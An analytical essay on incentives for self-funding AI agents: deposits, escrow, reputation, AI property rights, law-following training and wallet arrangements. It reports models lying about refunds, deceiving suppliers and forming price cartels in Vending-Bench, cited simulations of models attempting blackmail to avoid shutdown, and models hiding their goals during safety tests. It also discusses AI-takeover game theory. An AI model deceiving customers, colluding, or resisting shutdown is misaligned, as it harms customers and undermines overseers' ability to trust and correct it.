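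Arbel and colleagues cite Byrd's later paper, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025), for the claim that trading agents develop pump-and-dump strategies even when no human has asked them to. In the earlier paper, Byrd says more cautiously that the program "potentially executes" such manipulation.

The experiment included no fines and no regulator, so it can't show that penalties fail. It does suggest that a program may learn conduct the law forbids without any information about the law. Announcing a fine would not change this program's behaviour. Its developer would have to subtract the fine from its reward during training, or restrict what it could post. Byrd suggests research on training such programs to follow norms about the timing and content of their posts.

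Detection can also fail. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) studied a market where researchers assigned the agents roles, so the pattern of launching an asset, promoting it and selling out was partly built in. An automated gate intervened most strongly on suspected pump-and-dump activity, but it didn't block most of the events in its categories, and it didn't cover the agents' messages. A regulator who watched only blockchain payments would also miss the messages, which usually contain the lie that makes a sale fraudulent.

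### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench

Agents built on language models can at least read a rule. Andon Labs, which helped run the shop in Project Vend, tests such agents with a simulated business. As Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it, a model operates a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, paying daily fees and negotiating with suppliers, some of them hostile. The main score is an average over five runs, each starting with $500, and the model is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In Arena mode, several models run competing machines and can email one another.

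According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. It did so partly by lying, including telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Inc. reports that one refund the model offered and then reconsidered was worth $3.50. According to Claude World, an unofficial summary of Andon Labs' findings, the model also got a 40 percent discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In the Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

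Andon Labs has confirmed the main findings. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) states that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds.

Opus 4.6 may not have needed dishonesty to set its record. In its own review of the year, it credited "refund avoidance" with saving hundreds of dollars, but it beat Gemini 3 Pro by about $2,500. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company's model beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics. Altman had an interest in saying so, but a later test had a similar result. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion and GPT-5.5 never accepted. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. A market that rewarded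 only profit would therefore not always favour the dishonest agent.

The best evidence that a possible penalty affects a model's choices comes from Opus 4.8. In one run, it considered whether another agent might use the simulation's tool for reporting unfair behaviour to report it for collusion. It concluded that the rules allowed price coordination, joined the cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. Another time, it turned down a price-fixing deal as risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 colluded less often than earlier models and saw no instances of the deception those models had shown. When Opus 4.8 declined to misbehave, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity.

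If Andon Labs is right, some models already respond to an expected penalty. But the evidence is the model's written account of its decisions, which may not describe what caused them. This deterrence is also fragile, because Opus 4.8 colluded as soon as it decided the rules allowed collusion.

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, although Andon Labs found that a larger share of Fable 5's emails concerned coordination.

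Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If the guess is right, such a model would be least careful about things like skipped tests, which nobody notices until something breaks.

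In a later round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed with one another. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed.

Breaking a price-fixing agreement is good for customers, and no court would enforce one. But the website agent's customers would want to know whether it also broke its maintenance contracts. TechFeed also reports that Opus 5 made no false promises of refunds but ignored complaints from customers who should have received one, so those customers still lost their money.

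### Whether the need to earn leads to crime

Qu and colleagues expect some self-funding agents to drift into making money illegally, even if their deployers meant them to do honest work. An agent that keeps adjusting its methods to earn more may discover that spam or fraud pays better than lawful work. It can then refine the methods that succeed, unlike traditional malware, which usually stays as its author wrote it.

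Suppose sending spam would add $40 a day to the website agent's income, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that somebody would catch the agent and take its $30,000. The expected penalty would be $30 a day, so spam would be profitable. The agent would also have about a 90 percent chance of sending spam for 100 days without a penalty. If it learned only from its own results, it would then underestimate the risk and continue. An agent with just $900 left would face an expected penalty of only 90 cents a day.

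An agent doing honest work could plausibly take up crime because it needs money, but Qu and colleagues give only indirect evidence for this. They cite research on the use of language models for spam, phishing and social engineering (tricking people into giving something away), which shows that models can do these things but not that a need for money would lead an honest agent to do them.

Vending-Bench comes closer, since nobody told Opus 4.6 to lie about refunds. But the instructions to do whatever it takes could have encouraged the lying, and the model had the highest average balance, so a shortage of money doesn't obviously explain its misconduct. A desire to win would explain the results at least as well as a need to survive.

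Other evidence on survival pressure is mixed. Anthropic's published instructions for Project Vend warned Claude that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude's shop still lost money, so the warning didn't even make it thrifty. But this was a single shop, and there was no comparison shop without the warning. The OpenLife agents' move from a fixed balance to a daily allowance doesn't show whether survival pressure changes behaviour either, because the researchers changed too much else during the run.

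Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which AI models sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Researchers had designed these simulations to create conflicts between the models' goals. The results suggest that threatening a model's continued operation can lead to misconduct, but they don't show that a falling bank balance would have the same effect.

Qu and colleagues accept that training in legal and ethical limits can restrain the drift. An agent that won't send spam at any price never compares $40 with $30. GPT-5.5's refusals to collude and Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud are encouraging examples, though neither model had to earn its own running costs. Qu and colleagues think such training reduces the risk but is not a complete safeguard, because economic pressure continues as long as the agent runs and conditions may differ from those in training.

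New models do not always behave better than older ones. Andon Labs considered Fable 5 a partial step back from Opus 4.8, which it had tested less than two weeks earlier. A self-funding agent may also switch to a cheaper model by itself, as an automaton does when its credits run low. If the cheaper model has weaker limits, the agent would lose some of its restraint when it most needed money.

Byrd included no penalty, and Andon Labs didn't vary the penalties in these tests. A better experiment would give one model the same jobs many times while changing the fine, the chance of detection and the starting reserve one at a time. If Qu and colleagues are right, an agent that starts with $900 should accept more illegal jobs than the same agent starting with $30,000. If both accepted the same number, the need to survive would matter less than Qu and colleagues think, and regulators could concentrate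 on the choice of model.

### What simulations leave out

The models often identify their environment as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Such a model might behave better with real customers, or it might behave worse if it avoided misconduct in the simulation only because it expected a programmed punishment. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models distinguish benchmarks from real business as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life.

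Results also depend on the test. Days before Andon Labs published its findings on Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, since Anthropic used its standard audits and Andon Labs tested the model in a competition for money.

A simulated balance is only a score, so researchers can start another run when it reaches zero, whereas a real agent that runs out of money could lose its server and customers for good. Simulated customers also can't hire lawyers or complain to the agent's host.

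By the time a real penalty arrives, an agent may have lost its record of what it did. Its software has to shorten the record when it becomes too long for the model to read. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did worse at its highest reasoning setting because its record was shortened more than twice as often. If a court took money from the website agent a year after the accident, the agent might have no record of the skipped test and could treat the loss as just another cost.

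Researchers could study some of this without endangering strangers by giving agents real money and real customers, requiring a test before every update, and having separate software block unsafe updates. Each time an inspector found a skipped test, some agents would lose $5 and others $500. The inspector would check some agents weekly and others only after six months. The experiment would show whether agents test more when the penalty is larger or comes sooner, but small fines for harmless breaches wouldn't show how an agent behaves when it could lose everything.

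## Designs that reward lawful conduct

A penalty within days of a skipped test, or the prospect of losing future income, could influence the website agent more than damages a year later. Developers could also train the agent to obey the law even when nobody would notice a breach.

### Deposits that a platform can keep

A marketplace for AI agents could demand a deposit from each agent before giving it work, and keep the money if the agent broke a rule. Blockchain developers call the deposit a "stake" and its confiscation "slashing". The deposit only has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable, whereas a bond that secures damages has to cover the victim's loss.

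Let g be what an agent gains by breaking a rule once, p the probability that the marketplace detects the breach, and D the deposit. An agent that cheats gains g and loses an average of p × D, so honesty pays when

p × D > g, or D > g/p

The marketplace might require a test before every update and check one update in 100. Skipping a test saves the website agent $2, so a deposit of just over $200 is enough to deter it. The same deposit would deter an agent that skips every test until it is caught, because on average it would skip 100 tests and save $200 before losing the deposit.

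This is far less than the $62,500 that had to be at stake for the risk of an accident to make testing worthwhile. A careless agent causes an accident about once in ten years, but it skips a test about seven times a day, so an inspector has many more chances to catch it. The deposit wouldn't have compensated the company that lost its records, but it would have made the accident less likely. It would also work in variant C, because the marketplace can take the agent's money without knowing its deployer's name. The marketplace would have to hold the deposit until it had finished checking the agent's last jobs, or the agent could withdraw the money and then cheat.

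The formula assumes that the inspector makes no mistakes. If q is the probability that an honest agent loses its deposit, the condition becomes (p − q) × D > g. If the inspector wrongly failed one in five of the properly tested updates it checked, q would be 0.2 percent. The deposit would then have to be $250, and an honest agent would lose an average of $1,250 a year to wrong decisions, a quarter of what it spends on tests.

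The choice of who judges a breach therefore matters a great deal. Ethereum already requires operators of the computers that add transactions to its ledger to deposit at least 32 ether, and they lose some of it if they sign two contradictory blocks. The signatures prove the breach, so nobody has to judge it. A skipped test rarely leaves such clear proof. Xu suggests using sealed hardware to certify which program ran, which would let an agent prove that it had run a particular test. Somebody would still have to decide whether that test was a proper one for the update.

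A marketplace that keeps confiscated deposits has a reason to find breaches, and customers have a reason to complain if they receive the money instead. *Toward Web 4.0* lists a proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8033, under which a council of agents would settle questions. Its members would put up money and commit to their answers before revealing them, so that none could copy the others. But members that run on the same model could still make the same mistake.

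Even a fair judge can confiscate deposits only from agents that use the marketplace. An agent that finds customers through its own website can avoid paying a deposit unless its customers or suppliers require one.

### Reputation and escrow

An agent with a good reputation can lose future work by cheating. The website agent makes about $16 a day after paying for its tests. If it could defraud its customers of $3,000 but would then lose them all for good, the fraud would pay only if the agent otherwise expected to stay in business for less than about six months.

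That calculation changes if the agent can start again under a new name. Creating a key costs almost nothing, and if the new identity found as many customers as the old one within 30 days, the fraud would cost the agent less than $500 in lost income. The deterrent is the difference between what an established agent and a newcomer can earn. Customers can widen that gap by paying newcomers less or giving them only small jobs, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

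Xu proposes that agents without other assets use their reputations as collateral, and that permanent records of misconduct follow them. However, these records would be tied to a cryptographic key, and Xu also wants anyone to be able to create an identity by generating a key, so an agent could escape its record by generating a new one. He would score each kind of work separately. This helps customers, because a good programmer may be a poor writer, but an agent caught cheating at website maintenance could keep its good reputation for other work.

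A planned exit weakens reputation even when identities are expensive. An agent that will shut down on Friday has no future work to lose that day. If its customers know this, they won't trust it with Friday's work, so it has no future work to lose on Thursday either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Customers usually don't know the date, but the agent may, particularly if its money is running out. Letting agents sell their identities would help a little, because a good reputation would keep its value until the sale. But a fraudster might buy a trusted identity to use once.

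Escrow deals with this problem better because it holds back money that the agent has already earned. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation and places the payment in a smart contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money.

If the website agent's customers held back each payment for 30 days, $3,600 would be in escrow at any time, which is more than the $3,000 the agent could gain from the fraud. The agent could still lose that money after its last job, even if it changed its name. But it would need at least $2,700 to cover a month's bills while it waited. Website maintenance is also much harder to verify than a computation, so the customers would again need somebody to settle disputes.

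Neither design does much for the company that lost its records. The company had placed no money in escrow, and a skipped test damages the agent's reputation only if somebody discovers it. Customers might keep hiring an agent that was careless with other people's data, as long as it looked after theirs and charged less.

### A right to keep earnings

All these incentives work only if the agent can keep the money it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should guarantee this for advanced AI systems by letting them own property, make contracts and sue for damage. They also helped write the A-corp proposal, but this paper is about violent conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours.

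The model has two players, humans and AI systems, and each can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include switching an AI system off or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff, and the second is the AI systems'.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
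| **Humans ignore AI systems** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AI systems don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the AI systems. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

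Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would hardly help, because a system with the wrong goals already expects people to switch it off. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Trading is then each side's best choice as long as the other keeps trading and neither knows which trade will be the last.

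The model ignores the possibility that future trades are worth less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the future is too uncertain, no number of trades would make cooperation worthwhile. If there is a probability x after each trade that trading ends, the expected total payoff is 3/x, which exceeds 5,000 only when x is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, trade would need to have less than about a 20 percent chance of ending each year, although the payoffs behind this figure are only illustrative.

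Each side must also trust the other, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Let V be what a side expects to gain from continued trade, and r the probability that the other side will trade rather than attack. Trading is worth r × V on average, while attacking is worth 5,000r + 1,000(1 − r), so trading is better when r is greater than 1,000/(V − 4,000). A side must be 99.9 percent sure that the other won't attack if V is 5,001, but only 17 percent sure if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

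Studies of people provide some evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the general idea plausible, but the people in both studies already had similar needs and comparable power.

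Today's agents are too weak for this model to apply to them. Salib and Goldstein say that giving rights to systems that people can easily control would make little difference to the risk of catastrophe. If the website agent had a right to keep its earnings, the firm in variant A could not empty the wallet, which would leave more money for a victim and give a court something to take. But $30,000 would still be too little to make testing worthwhile.

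### Wealth, power and the limits of the bargain

The main objection to these rights is that AI systems could use their earnings to become powerful enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. A system that cooperated with humans while it was moderately strong might buy more computing power, improve itself, and attack once it no longer needed them. People would then face a stronger opponent than if the conflict had come earlier.

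They reply in part that conflict is wasteful even for a strong system. If a war destroyed 20 percent of all resources and each side had an equal chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent. Both would do better by agreeing on a split that gave each more than 40 percent. Only an extremely powerful system could win without risk or destruction.

The rest of the reply is that people could still sell their labor. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in fees, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. AI systems might likewise hire people for tasks that the systems could do better themselves. This shows that trade can remain worthwhile, but not that people could live on what they earned from it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument fails if AI systems run short of something people need to survive,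 such as energy.

They would also attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped a system gain power, since the breach might not yet have harmed anyone. These rules are sensible, but enforcing them depends on regulators noticing breaches, and the systems may be better at hiding breaches than regulators are at finding them.

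The proposal also depends on AI systems trusting people to respect their rights. Yet Salib and Goldstein answer the concern that rights might be impossible to withdraw by saying that people would probably override them after a frightening incident. This reassures people but gives AI systems less reason to rely on the rights. The best defence of the proposal is probably that people would have their own reason to respect the rights as long as trade remained valuable.

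*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take them away. This stronger protection would be worse for an accident victim than an ordinary property right. A court can seize ordinary property to pay a judgment, but it might be unable to seize the money that the website agent needed for its server.

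### Training agents to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law for its own sake. An earlier online post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines such a system as one that rigorously complies with a specified set of human rules, as if they applied to it as they do to a person. The system would be "intrinsically motivated" to comply, whether or not its human principal wanted it to.

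Developers could encourage AI systems to follow the law with methods they already use. They train models by having people or other models judge their outputs against written specifications, and some models consult those specifications before answering. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using legal rules in the same way and giving the system a searchable, regularly updated database of each country's laws. The system need not be a legal person, so laws that deny AI legal personhood wouldn't prevent this.

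An agent that really wanted to follow the law would do so even if it had no money to lose and nobody was watching. This would help in variant C, where the deployer is anonymous. It would also avoid a weakness of Claude Opus 4.8, which joined a price cartel in a simulation after deciding that the rules allowed it. A law-following agent would consider whether real law permits price-fixing as well as whether a competitor might report it.

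The website agent would still have to work out how many tests the law required, because negligence law requires reasonable care but does not specify a number. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent, an approach associated with *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Each test costs $2 and prevents an average of $16 of harm, so the agent should run it. In practice, the agent would have to guess the probabilities used to calculate that average.

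Laws can also conflict. The agent's server, deployer, customer and victim might be in four different countries, and Kolt and colleagues list each of these locations as a possible basis for choosing the applicable law. One country's court might order the agent to keep records that another country's privacy law requires it to delete. The agent could not obey both, so its designer would have to specify which law takes priority or have the agent stop and ask someone, though a self-funding agent may have nobody to ask.

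Unjust laws raise the hardest problem. A reader of the post *Law-Following AI 3* objected that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis, and also mentioned escaped slaves. The reply to a related objection in the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1* was that an AI need only follow a defined set of laws. A set limited to crimes such as murder, theft and fraud would avoid the worst of these cases, because it wouldn't require an agent to help the police.

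But someone then has to choose the laws. Kolt and colleagues argue that law is a better guide than a company's private policy because it comes from public, accountable institutions. That advantage shrinks if the company decides which laws count. Kolt and colleagues also describe legal compliance as a "lower bound", so an agent could still refuse to do something lawful but cruel.

Giving a model a lasting motive to obey the law may be harder than choosing the rules. Salib and Goldstein cite research in which models hid their real goals during safety tests, so a model might obey the law only when it detects a test. A deployer using published weights could also retrain the model to disobey. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the further problem that advanced agents may help make and enforce the laws they are supposed to follow. An agent with money could obey every law while paying lobbyists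 to weaken the ones that cost it most.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". Salib and Goldstein want to add outside pressure by allowing agents to be sued and lose money. The two approaches complement each other because penalties matter most when training has failed.

### Norms that no law states

An agent can obey every law and still behave badly. When a volunteer rejected a change that the agent MJ Rathbun had proposed to Matplotlib, the agent published an attack on his character. Most programmers would consider that unacceptable, whether or not it was unlawful. If the website agent's update is deleting files, the agent may have no legal duty to tell the host within minutes, but a decent human technician would, and the host might then save some of the files.

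People often enforce such norms without help from the law. Salib and Goldstein discuss Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, which argues that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most disputes through informal norms and concern for their reputations. They think this works less well among strangers, and that an economy full of AI agents would need formal law even more than ours does. Xu adds that nobody can shame an agent into compliance.

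Developers would therefore have to train agents to respect norms as well as laws, which is harder in one respect because norms have no official text. Norms also vary from place to place, so a blunt bug report might be normal on one software project and rude on another. Automaton's constitution goes beyond the law but leaves such details to the model's judgment. A platform can write some of its norms into rules and enforce them with deposits, although an agent might then learn to follow only the written rules.

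### Who takes the profit

The deployer's incentives also matter, and depend partly on who gets the agent's surplus. Qu and colleagues describe three wallet arrangements: the agent keeps all the surplus, shares one wallet with the deployer, or pays the deployer part of the surplus.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) presents a principle from economics for choosing among such arrangements. When a contract can't cover every situation, joint profit is highest if property rights go to the party whose decisions outside the contract's terms affect that profit most. For a new agent, that party is probably the deployer, who chooses the model and the safeguards. Once the agent has operated alone for three years, it may be the agent itself. But joint profit doesn't include harm to people outside the contract, so the most profitable arrangement may not be the safest.

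Suppose the deployer can spend $6,000 a year on supervision to ensure that the website agent tests every update. The tests reduce the agent's profit by $5,000 and expected harm by $40,000. A deployer who takes the profit but isn't liable for the harm has no financial reason to supervise the agent, because they would pay for the supervision and receive less profit.

The deployer's incentives change if it must pay for the same share of the harm as it receives of the profit. A deployer with a share s would then gain an average of s × $35,000 from supervising the agent, which exceeds the cost of supervision when s is more than about 17 percent. The table assumes that the agent pays for none of the harm and that the surplus-sharing agent pays its deployer 20 percent.

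| Wallet arrangement | Can the deployer cut off the money? | Deployer's annual gain from tests | Worth $6,000 of supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | $0 | No |
| Shared | Yes | $35,000 | Yes |
| 20 percent of surplus | Not the private balance | $7,000 | Barely |

Basing liability on profit is fair in the sense that people who benefit from a risk also pay for it. It is also reasonably practical, since regular payments leave a trail that may lead to an anonymous deployer. But a rule based only on profit would reward a deployer who launches an agent with an independent wallet and then abandons it. Deployers could also disguise their share of the profit as a consulting fee.

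Qu and colleagues' proposal avoids the larger gap by covering people who materially enable an agent as well as those who benefit from it. If the deployer were liable for all the harm regardless of its share, supervision would be worthwhile under all three arrangements. A deployer that no longer had access couldn't supervise the agent, so full liability could only influence its decisions before launch. Someone who received only a small share would usually have less control, so proportional liability seems more reasonable for them.

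Profit can also give a deployer reasons to make an agent harder for others to supervise. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform may be a better long-term investment, because no platform can end its income by closing an account. A deployer who lives on the surplus therefore has a reason to help the agent survive a shutdown by its host.

### What agents used in 2025 and 2026

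Of these designs, agents have used reputation most visibly, with poor results, since most reviewers under the ERC-8004 standard appeared to be fake. *Toward Web 4.0* identifies PAN Network as one of the few projects to build on the standard. PAN Network combines ERC-8004 with x402 payments so that agents can find one another, negotiate prices and pay. This helps agents trade, but it doesn't show that a good record makes an agent more honest.

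Forfeitable deposits have a longer history with blockchain operators than with AI agents. Truth Terminal, the automatons and sami are not known to have posted any, so their behaviour is not evidence of whether deposits work. Websites imposed a cruder penalty on sami by banning or suspending its accounts. It lost opportunities to earn as a result, but the bans seem to have had more to do with its being a program than with any dishonesty.

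No agent has the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. Spore.fun's sealed hardware provides a technical substitute for them, but its agents' token sales are not much like the repeated, mutually useful trade in their model.

Training is much more widely used, although Kolt and colleagues note that developers mostly train models to follow company policies and users' preferences, not the law itself. The models in the simulated businesses varied a good deal in how lawfully they behaved.

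No one has properly compared the wallet arrangements either. Andy Ayrey supervised Truth Terminal closely, as we would expect from a deployer with a stake in the outcome, but he was also an artist looking after his own project and might have done so anyway. A fair test would give similar agents different wallet arrangements and record how often their deployers checked on them.
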